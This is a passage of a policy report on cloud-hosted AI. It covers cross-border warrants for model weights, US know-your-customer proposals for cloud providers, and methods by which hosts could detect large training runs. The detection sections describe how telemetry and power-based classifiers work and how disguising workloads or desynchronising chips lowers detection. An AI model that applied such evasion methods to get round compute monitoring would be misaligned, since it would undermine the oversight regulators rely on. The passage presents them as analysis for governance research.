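China's rule is simpler and stricter. Under Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. The law makes no exception for narrow or reasonable orders. Authorities can fine violators up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious, and can also close the business.

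### A British model on a server in Singapore

Suppose a London company keeps its model's weights in Singapore, on storage it rents from an American provider. US prosecutors suspect that the company built the model with stolen trade secrets and obtain a warrant for the weights. The company persuades a London court to order the provider not to release them.

The provider can retrieve the file, so it can't avoid the warrant just because the file is in Singapore. It can try the 14-day procedure, because the customer is foreign and Britain has an agreement with the United States. It would also have to persuade the judge that Britain meets the other condition for a qualifying government, and that weights count as the content of a communication. The argument about weights is easier to make for a file the customer uploaded than for weights that a training job created on the provider's own machines.

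The provider must preserve the weights in the meantime, but ordinarily does not have to hand them over. The American judge can cancel the warrant only if disclosure would break British law, the customer is foreign and does not reside in the United States, and the interests of justice favour cancelling. To assess the interests of justice, the judge considers how important the weights are to the investigation, Britain's interest in secrecy, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's and provider's ties to the United States, and whether prosecutors could get the weights another way. The CLOUD Act's list of factors doesn't include where the weights are stored. If the judge upholds the warrant and the London court still forbids disclosure, the provider has to disobey one of the two courts.

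The provider would also have to apply the Article 32 tests before complying if the weights were in Dublin. If they were in Shanghai, it would need China's approval and could not use the 14-day procedure, because China has no agreement with the United States. It could still plead comity, but American courts have enforced demands that conflict with Chinese law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had withheld records, arguing that Chinese law required them to.

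### What a host can hand over

An order is of little use to investigators if the provider can produce only encrypted data. This table covers cases in which the provider still has the data and any customer who keeps its own keys stores them outside the provider's systems.

| Data | Ordinary rental | Customer keeps the storage keys | Confidential computing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Readable copy | Encrypted file, though a readable copy is in memory while the model runs | Encrypted copy |
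| Training data | Readable copy | Encrypted files, though the parts in use are readable in memory | Encrypted copy |
| Prompts and answers | Readable if stored, and readable during processing on a managed platform | Stored copies encrypted, but still readable during processing | Encrypted, if the whole service runs on protected hardware |
| The provider's own logs of logins and machine use | Readable | Readable | Readable |
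| Billing and account records | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Even when customers hold their own encryption keys, model weights are exposed while in use, because an ordinary chip needs them unencrypted. Investigators would probably need the provider to copy the weights from the machine's memory, which is a much bigger request than copying a stored file. Confidential computing removes most of this exposure. The chip sends the customer a signed report showing that its protections are on, and the customer's own system releases the keys only after checking the report. The provider can still give investigators an encrypted copy, but to read it they would have to get the key from the customer or find a flaw in the hardware.

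*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a Stanford law student's note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reports that the three largest clouds all offer both protections. Amazon says its own staff cannot get into its confidential system, even for maintenance. Customers who don't turn these features on have to rely more on the provider's policy. Amazon promises to disclose customer content only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft insists on valid legal process, and says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Lu finds Google's terms less explicit about when the company may access customer data.

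In its reports on government data requests up to 2025, Amazon Web Services said that since July 2020 no request had led it to give the US government any content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. That is a good sign for foreign customers, but it doesn't commit Amazon to refusing a valid warrant. US law lets companies publish only ranges for national security demands. Amazon has reported 0 to 249 for a six-month period, which doesn't show whether it received any.

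### Microsoft's testimony and Europe's sovereign clouds

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. Testifying under oath, Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened and that Microsoft would contest requests that had no proper basis. Given the CLOUD Act, he could hardly have answered otherwise under oath, because Microsoft can object to a warrant but can't guarantee that a judge will agree.

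Several European governments want "sovereign" clouds, which foreign governments cannot access or switch off. France has one of the strictest standards, SecNumCloud, run by its cybersecurity agency. Certified providers must have their headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may own no more than 24 per cent individually or 39 per cent together. A 2024 French law requires state bodies to use cloud services with this kind of protection for especially sensitive data. The European Commission took a more graduated approach in October 2025, when it opened a €180 million tender for cloud services for EU institutions. The tender rates bidders from 0 to 4 on matters such as exposure to foreign law, control of operations and the origin of hardware and software.

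American companies have responded with European versions of their services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with separate local companies and staff in the EU. That protects customers against some kinds of interference, but Amazon still owns the local companies. If Amazon can make them retrieve a customer's data, a US court may well decide that Amazon controls that data.

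S3NS, a French company controlled by the French defence group Thales, fares better under the control test. It runs Google's cloud software in its own data centres and received SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. A US warrant served on Google should get little from S3NS, since Google neither holds the data nor controls the company. However, S3NS still needs software updates from Google, and American sanctions or export controls could cut those off. A European company hosting AI also needs chips, and the leading ones are American designs.

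### Could the US government make hosts monitor their customers?

These orders all concern data that a host already has. Some proposals for AI regulation would also have hosts watch for certain training runs and report them. Lu examines whether the US Constitution allows this, starting with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not private companies, so a host may generally inspect its customers' data for its own reasons. It becomes a government agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Lu compares this with the law on child abuse images, under which online services must report any they find but need not look for them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google, which had chosen to scan files for such images, was not acting for the government. Lu thinks that, by the same reasoning, the government could make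 a host report a dangerous training run it already knows about. A duty to open customers' files and look for such runs would be much riskier. The large hosts show no public sign of inspecting the models on their machines, so they could hardly claim a business reason for doing so.

If a host's software flags a training run and no employee checks it, officials may need a warrant to open the customer's files, because they may learn more than the host knew. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open images flagged this way. The question would matter even more for AI training, where a flag would rest on much less certain evidence than a match with a known image.

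Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, because encryption is like locking a briefcase, which courts accept as a sign that the owner expects privacy. In 2001, the legal scholar Orin Kerr argued instead that encryption is closer to writing in code or a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from having their words deciphered. Kerr's argument is strongest when the government already has the encrypted text lawfully, and weaker when it orders a host to retrieve the readable version from a customer's machine.

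The third-party doctrine gives supporters of monitoring a strong reply on basic usage records. Under the doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. Lu accepts that the doctrine probably covers records of how much computing a customer bought and used, which hosts keep for their own business, but not encrypted files.

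The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine after Lu's note appeared. In *Chatrie v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), it held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained Google's records of phones near a robbed credit union in Virginia. The majority rejected the government's arguments that the suspect had shared the data with Google and that two hours of it revealed little. It found location records far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and compared them to emails and documents that users see as their own even on Google's servers. That comparison supports Lu's argument about weights and training data. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects courts to protect more kinds of cloud data, though it notes that the bank and phone rulings still stand.

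Billing records look much more like the old bank records. A detailed log could reveal when an AI company was training its next model. That is a valuable secret, but it is very different from the visits to doctors and private homes that concerned the Court. Some state courts also still apply the doctrine broadly. In 2025, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to a summary by Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. A tally of chip-hours would probably get no more protection than those search records.

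The customers that most worry the US government may have the weakest Fourth Amendment claim. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect the home in Mexico of a Mexican citizen with no substantial ties to the United States. Under that decision, a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would struggle to claim protection. Lu's argument is more useful to American developers, whose data a broad monitoring rule would also expose.

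A host might try to avoid the issue by getting customers' consent in its terms of service, but courts also disagree about whether this works. In 2010 an appeals court in Ohio ruled that an email provider's right to access messages did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a user had accepted Microsoft's scanning of private folders by agreeing to its terms. The three big cloud companies did not state in their terms that they would monitor content for law enforcement, so Lu doubts that the terms would count as consent to such searches.

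Lu's other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually allow the government to require factual disclosures from businesses if they are uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A customer's name or the length of a training run would qualify. A judgement that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack is much less clearly factual, and courts might demand a stronger justification for making hosts report it.

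Lu also argues that forcing a host to write software that defeats its own encryption would be compelled speech. This is the least certain part of Lu's argument. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way and the court never decided the question. Judges have treated encryption code as speech when academics published it to share ideas, but code that a company writes only to unlock data looks more like a tool. Lu replies that a cloud company's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, but many products reflect their makers' values, and governments routinely regulate them.

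Lu recommends limiting any reporting duty to objective usage figures and account details, which hosts already have. That would avoid most of the constitutional problems, though Lu acknowledges that regulators would learn less.

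## US plans to make cloud firms identify their customers, 2021 to 2025

When the Commerce Department asked cloud companies in 2021 what information they collected from new customers, they usually named an email address and a payment method. A company could face a penalty for serving a sanctioned customer, but no law required it to identify its customers. The first Trump administration set out to require identification in order to catch hackers, and the Biden administration extended the plan to cover foreigners who train large AI models.

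### From hackers to AI training

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) links the order to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers connected to Russia broke into US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. A hacker can rent a virtual machine, attack from it, erase it and rent another before investigators obtain any records. The law firm Freshfields, in *Does the IaaS order represent the emergence of anti-cloud laundering law?*, compared this to whack-a-mole and noted that hackers are even harder to trace when server time passes through a chain of resellers.

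The order told Commerce to write rules that would make US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. Commerce would also gain the power to cut off foreign hackers. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose the rules, according to *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services*. Commerce missed that deadline. It asked for preliminary comments in September 2021, received 21, and published no draft until January 2024. Allison and Triolo say the effort stalled after industry pushed back.

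By then AI had become a second reason to identify customers. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but not their rental. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks on only the largest users of AI chips. A provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into a total number of operations. A customer approaching a set threshold would have to supply its registration papers, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of its intended use.

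The provider would check these details against government registers and sanctions lists. It would report only customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile, for instance because the source of their money was unclear or they wanted far more computing than the leading models had needed. Egan and Heim suggested starting at GPT-4's level, on the order of 10^25 FLOP, which only a handful of models had reached.

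They opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. A company that buys a chip keeps it and can combine it with others for any purpose, whereas a company that rents one gets a limited amount of computing, which the provider can stop at any time. American clouds would also lose business under a ban while China built up its own. They preferred to require a licence for selling large amounts of computing to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need licences for controlled goods. Their argument works only if somebody intervenes before the customer has trained a model and downloaded it. After that, the provider cannot take the model back, just as a chip maker cannot recall an exported chip.

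President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed Commerce to propose that US cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities and submit the same reports. Egan and Heim had wanted providers to check large users of any nationality and report only the suspicious ones, whereas the order called for reports on all such training runs by foreign customers, suspicious or not.

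### What the January 2024 draft required

Commerce drafted a single rule to implement both orders, published on 29 January 2024 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covered American IaaS providers of any size, including their free trials and proxy services. American resellers had the same duties as the companies that supplied them. The draft did not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as US providers, because companies had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order.

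Take again the robotics firm in Shenzhen that wants to rent H100s in Virginia. The provider would first find out whether the firm and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 per cent of the firm or had substantial control over it. If they were all American, the provider's duties would end there. Since this firm is Chinese, the provider would have to collect:

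- the names and addresses of the firm and its owners, and the places from which they would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the firm logged in, with dates and times.

The provider would then verify the firm's identity before opening the account, using documents or other evidence. It could choose its own method, but would have to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Commerce left out national identity numbers because the earlier comments had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. The provider would also need a written plan for when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it couldn't verify the customer. It would have to keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

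After passing these checks, the Shenzhen firm could rent the chips. The draft required providers to identify Chinese customers but did not prohibit serving them.

If the firm went instead to a Singapore company that resold the Virginia provider's machines, the reseller would have to make the same checks, and the American provider would be responsible for the reseller's compliance. If Commerce asked to see the reseller's written programme, the provider would have ten days to produce it. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have 30 days to end the relationship.

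Each year, every provider would certify that its programme met the rules and had been updated for new threats. It would tell Commerce how it verified customers and detected attacks, how many customers it had and which foreign resellers it used. It would also list the foreign accounts it could not verify and the date it would close each one. Commerce could request an audit. Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. People who wilfully broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

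A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". The provider would watch for warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers, unusual account activity or complaints from victims, and then contact the customer, suspend the account or call the police. Before granting the exemption, Commerce would consider whether the provider helped investigators and belonged to a consortium for detecting abuse. This alternative made sense for hacking, since a hacker who passes an identity check with a convincing false identity may still use the account in suspicious ways. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

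Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict the accounts of a foreign person who repeatedly used American servers for cyberattacks or resold them to people who did. An order could also cover everyone in a country where a significant number of people did either. Commerce first had to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business. An order lasted up to a year unless Commerce renewed it. The draft's text gave providers at least 180 days to comply, although the figure in its explanatory notes was 30. Either period is too long to stop a hacker who keeps changing servers, so the power was better suited to a reseller that made a business of serving hackers.

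### Reports on foreign training runs

The AI part of the draft gave a provider 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run, counted from when the deal took place or when the provider learned of it. As in the export rules, being aware that something was highly probable counted as knowing it. The report would identify the customer and estimate the number of operations, the start and finish dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any unauthorised access to them in the past four years.

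Commerce gave examples of how the reporting requirement would apply. A US cloud company that invested in a foreign start-up by giving it computing credits would have to file a report if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use them for such a model. A training job that began below the threshold could become reportable partway through if the model turned out to be more capable than planned. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client in another company's data centre, the American company would have to report it, rather than the data centre's owner.

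The draft described the models it covered as ones that could aid cyberattacks, including by finding software flaws or spreading disinformation. It did not specify how large a training run had to be and left the technical conditions to later notices. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that those conditions "may include" an amount of computing.

### Objections and answers

Commerce received 522 submissions on its proposed rule, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some critics shared the department's aims. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign hackers should not exploit American clouds, but thought the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

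Commerce estimated that the plan would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many American companies resold cloud services. The low estimate assumed 25 providers, and the high one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though Commerce thought most of them would not be affected. Commerce expected a check on one customer to take 20 minutes. BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, replied that providers would have to examine all their customers to find the foreign ones, often by reading ownership documents in several languages.

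Smaller hosts objected too. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a trade group whose members are mostly small or medium-sized, asked Commerce to reconsider the rule. Commerce had already decided against exempting small companies because attackers could use them instead, though it did let small resellers adopt their supplier's programme. Its reason for including small hosts is sound for hacking, which may need only one cheap server, but it hardly applies to large AI training runs. BSA asked Commerce to write separate rules for the two problems.

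Many companies worried about losing customers abroad. BSA argued that a customer that had to wait for verification before using an American cloud might choose a foreign one that let it start immediately. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which Japanese and German business groups also signed, suggested limiting the training reports to customers from "countries of concern". Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts had warned President Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could slow AI development in other countries.

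Defenders of the rule could answer the objections to the training reports by arguing that only a few foreign companies had the money to train such large models, and that most of the important ones in allied countries had already agreed to share similar information voluntarily. Allison and Triolo found this persuasive enough to predict that complaints would not stop the rule. The argument does not address objections to the identity checks, which applied to every foreign customer, including one who rented a single small server.

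The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the identity checks a threat to free speech. BSA wanted providers to delete the records after 90 days instead of two years because stored identity data attracts thieves. Commerce thought investigators might need the longer period and required providers to protect the records and limit who could see them.

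BSA also said that an American provider can't see into a reseller's business and so can't judge whether the reseller is making a "good-faith" effort against abuse. The draft required a provider to close a reseller's account only once the provider had evidence of a problem. But it also required the provider to file a yearly certification for each foreign reseller, which would largely have to rely on what the reseller told the provider.

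BSA asked for a fixed reporting threshold for AI training of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in Executive Order 14110. It admitted that this would catch some harmless computing and miss some powerful small models, but said providers would at least know when they had to report. It also pointed out that providers generally don't know how a customer protects its model weights or whether someone has stolen them. Providers would have to ask the customer, who might have good reason not to answer.

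The most serious legal objection was based on the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law at issue in the Dublin email case. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, explain that, with a few exceptions, the act forbids providers of public computing services to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Commerce wanted the same kind of records without any of these. It relied on the president's emergency economic powers, but Salgado and Litt argue that these come from a general 1970s law, which does not override a later and more specific one. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group that supported the fight against foreign hackers, agreed that the reports would make providers break the law. In the draft, Commerce stated that its proposal conflicted with no federal rules, and did not mention the act.

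The act allows disclosure when the customer consents, so Commerce might have told providers to make consent a condition of opening an account. BSA preferred that foreign customers report their own training runs to the US government. The provider would check only that a customer had done so. That would avoid most of the legal problem and still give the provider a useful role, since it knows how many chip-hours the customer has bought and can ask about a missing report.

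### How far the comparison with banks holds

Supporters of the plan often compared clouds with banks, which have had to identify their customers for decades.

| | US banks | Egan and Heim's scheme | January 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | Account holders | Those near a computing threshold | All foreign customers |
| Reports to the government | Suspicious activity, and cash transactions over $10,000 in a day | Customers who fit a high-risk profile | Foreign training runs of large models that could aid cyberattacks |
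| International standard-setter | Financial Action Task Force | None yet | None |

Banks' identity checks carry over fairly well to cloud providers. A company with a bank account has already had to show who owns it, so Egan and Heim expect it to have the documents ready for a cloud provider. The 25 per cent ownership test in the draft matches the one the US Treasury uses to identify the people behind shell companies.

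The banks' experience also shows some risks. Regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them. Reporting and evasion both rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers split large sums into deposits below $10,000, a practice called structuring, until Congress made it a crime. Compliance with financial crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim hoped their scheme would be much cheaper because it covered so few customers. The January 2024 draft lost that advantage by extending identity checks to all foreign customers.

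The larger difference is in the records. A bank records the payer, recipient, amount and time of each payment. A launderer has to move money, so these records describe the act that investigators are looking for, and the recipient's bank holds a matching entry. A cloud company's invoice might show that a customer used 10,000 chips for a month, but not whether the customer trained a model to find software flaws, trained one to forecast the weather or answered chatbot questions. No second company has a matching record. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing, although the type of cluster and the way its chips are connected may give clues.

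An invoice is still good evidence of how much computing a customer bought. The comparison with banks therefore works for a rule based on size, such as the banks' $10,000 threshold, but works badly for a rule based on purpose. The January 2024 draft asked providers to recognise models that could help hackers, and postponed the technical conditions that might have let providers judge models by size instead.

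A customer could evade even a rule based on size by dividing its work among several cloud providers so that none of them saw the total. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but noted that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Governments that oversee banks also cooperate across borders through the Financial Action Task Force and a network of 166 financial intelligence units, but cloud regulators had nothing comparable in 2023.

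### After the revocation of Order 14110

Allison and Triolo reported that officials aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2024, and Akin Gump also expected a final rule, but the year ended without one. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Order 14110. This removed the instructions Commerce had relied on for the training reports and the identity checks by foreign resellers.

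Trump left his own Order 13984 in place and has since renewed the national emergency on which it rests. Under the order, Commerce must still make American providers verify foreign customers, with exemptions for good security programmes and a power to cut off offenders. But providers still had no binding duty to do this in spring 2026, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

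The article calls for bringing customer checks back, this time mainly to keep Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. It says journalists, not the government, discovered that Shenzhen University had used restricted chips through Amazon's cloud. It recommends adopting the checks alongside the pending Remote Access Security Act, since a provider can't refuse a restricted customer without knowing who the customer is. It also argues that identity checks would not let the government see what customers do on the cloud. That is true of names and ownership papers, but the training reports in the 2024 draft would have revealed a good deal about customers' work to the government.

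Even if the old draft had been finalised, the gap that worries the fellow would have remained. The draft covered American providers and, through them, their foreign resellers. A Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out from its own data centre would have been neither, so it could have served the Shenzhen firm without asking its name. The United States can impose requirements on such a company through chip export licences, and BIS attached customer checks to some of them in January 2026.

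## What providers can observe and enforce: the 2024 proposal and later findings

The January 2024 draft would have required American hosts to report certain training runs, but it included no method for recognising them. In March, Lennart Heim and seven co-authors addressed this problem in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They began by noting that AI regulation generally relies on what developers report about themselves, and that a developer racing to finish a valuable model has reasons to leave things out. The developer's host is a second source of information. The host can also ignore nearly all its customers, because very few rent enough chips to train a leading model.

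The scheme would add duties for compute providers to the existing rules on developers. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

### Four roles for a host

As a securer, the provider protects its buildings, machines and networks to stop anyone from stealing a model or disabling the services that depend on it. Heim's group thought a careful provider and a careful customer could together keep out opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

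Record keeping requires the least change, since billing already produces most of the records. The provider would store them securely and hand them over when the law required it, for instance to help investigators find out who built a system involved in an accident. The provider could also give the government anonymous totals showing how much computing the country's AI companies use.

A provider acting as a verifier has to actively check what customers tell it. If a customer says it is training several small models rather than one large one, the provider compares that claim with how the machines are behaving. The provider could also withhold a large block of chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government of the planned training run.

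As an enforcer, a provider limits or stops a customer's work. *Governing Through the Cloud* separates this role from verification, because a provider might act on a police tip without having detected anything itself, and a regulator might impose a fine for a violation that the provider detected.

Unlike Executive Order 14110, the scheme would have hosts check large American developers too, which the eight authors acknowledged would probably require new legislation. They also expected customers to move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted the scheme. Selling advanced chips only to countries that joined could help persuade governments, though it could also reduce American chip makers' sales. The authors described all this as a conceptual model that still needed legal and technical work.

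### What a host can see

A host knows a great deal about the machines and very little about what is on them.

| Information | When the host has it | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login addresses | Already holds it | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Already holds it | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Usually holds it already | Partly, by making the work less efficient |
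| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some hosts collect it | Partly, by making the work less efficient |
| Purpose of the job, proof of notifying a regulator | If the customer cooperates | Yes, unless someone checks |
| Signed hardware report on the software that is running | If the customer cooperates | Only by defeating the hardware's protections |
| Model design, training data, safety test results | Only by inspecting code or data | The host does not normally look |

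Most of this comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew on six interviews with large and small hosts and on published privacy policies. The hosts often collected detailed readings from their machines to improve their service, but what they can collect depends on the contract. Some customers rent "bare metal" servers and supply all the software. The host then has no program of its own on the machine, but it still runs the network and can measure the machine's power use.

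### Telling training from other work

Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass), calculate how every weight should change (the backward pass) and update the weights. Answering a user's question (inference) takes only the forward pass. The backward pass needs about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the same model on it.

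During a large training run, the power draw of the whole cluster also falls and rises roughly once a second, because the chips exchange results after each step before starting the next. A cluster that serves users has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at random and the work changes from moment to moment. It also exchanges far more data with the internet. Scientific simulations are harder to distinguish from training, since they can occupy AI chips for weeks and can have regular cycles of their own.

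*Governing Through the Cloud* outlines how a host could use these differences. The host would list the few hardware set-ups it offers that can train a leading model, and record how known jobs behave on each. It would use those records to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types. A customer who rented one of these set-ups would declare what it was for. The host would check the declaration using the thresholds or classifier, and staff would follow up if the result contradicted the declaration or was unclear.

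The best evidence in 2024 came from a public set of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster. Classifiers trained on it told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. The eight authors doubted that they would be as accurate on a commercial cloud. Researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, using standard software on a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent is also high when each error may get an innocent customer reported to a regulator.

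Newer studies report better results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including 421 disguised training runs. Their classifier used nine routine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second without measurably slowing the work or inspecting any code or data. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It also worked on undisguised jobs from chip models absent from its training data, provided that the data covered a variety of other chips. A rival method that reads more detailed counters adds at least 1,200 per cent to a job's running time, which makes it impractical for commercial use.

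Even these error rates would produce many false alarms. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Suppose a host checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs. It would catch about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The rates are for 30-second samples, and a host that watched for days could remove some of the errors, but not those caused by a job that looks like training the whole time.

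Disguise lowers the accuracy further. For jobs on a single chip, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest unfamiliar disguises, designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When training was spread over several chips, as large models require, the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it because the traffic between chips revealed it. However, the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and a leading model trains on tens of thousands.

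All these readings come from software on the host's machines. A host monitoring a customer can trust them if it controls that software, but a regulator that suspects the host cannot, because the host could invent readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on AI models new to the classifier. The methods they tried for disguising the work slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip measured this way.

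A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install, and even a data-centre landlord who never logs in to a tenant's servers could have one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the repeating pattern of a training run, tracking the pattern as it sped up and slowed down. When nobody tried to disguise the training, they detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise kept 13 per cent of simulated runs undetected for a whole day, but in a small real experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well.

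The result is promising for a cheap instrument, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other software with a similar cycle would trigger it. It would also miss training methods that rarely synchronise the chips, as some methods for training across several sites do, because they don't produce that cycle.

### A host can estimate size but not danger

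*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer uses. The simplest method uses the customer's invoice and an assumed utilisation rate. A better one uses the chips' counters, or traffic and power readings. Both methods give only an upper limit for any single run, because a customer may divide its chips between one large model, several small ones and a service for users. To narrow the estimate, the provider has to work out which chips are running which job, and traffic between the chips helps show this.

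The 2024 proposal estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. For the same duration and utilisation, a calculation using the H100's dense 16-bit speed gives about 38,000 chips. A provider that checked only customers using at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some runs that reach the threshold.

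Even an exact estimate doesn't show what the model can do. Two companies could train models of the same design and size on identical clusters for the same two months, one on court judgments and the other on virus research. The host would see the same chips, hours, power draw and traffic, because the chips do the same arithmetic whatever the text is about. To tell the models apart, somebody would have to look at the data or test the finished models.

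Size is a rough guide to danger for other reasons too. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original. A developer can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, which then performs well for its size. A host that looked only for huge runs would miss both. A host can reasonably tell a regulator that a customer may have passed a threshold, but it cannot certify that a model is safe or dangerous.

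### Proof without inspection

Confidential computing could let a customer prove things about its workload that the host cannot see. The hardware measures the customer's software as it loads and can include that measurement in a signed report. A regulator checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the measurement matches the program it expected. If both checks pass, the regulator can rely on what that program reports without seeing the customer's model or data.

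In a safety test, for example, the regulator and the developer agree on a testing program, the developer loads the program along with its secret model, and only the score and the signed report come out. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes audits of this kind. The same method could show which data a training program used or how much computing it did, but researchers have done less work on that.

The hardware has improved quickly. In April 2026, Ansari still rated signed reports on AI jobs as needing research, partly because Nvidia's confidential computing did not support work spread over several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between several chips as well as the path to the main processor, so that limit is out of date. This is still far from producing one signed report that covers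 a training run on tens of thousands of chips.

Inference is easier because it often fits on one machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a small Llama model and close to zero for one almost nine times as large. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a confidential inference service that Microsoft already sells, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model and its software.

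A signed report covers only the job that produced it, so it can't rule out that the customer ran other jobs on other machines. It also depends on the security of the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken earlier protections of this type, especially Intel's SGX. Most such systems are not guaranteed to withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. This is a minor problem when the customer is remote, but a serious one when the regulator suspects the data center's owner.

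Another method would rely less on the hardware. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used in between. An inspector could then rerun a few segments of the training on a trusted cluster and check whether the results matched. Nobody has yet produced a version that is both provably secure and efficient.

### From a warning to a suspension

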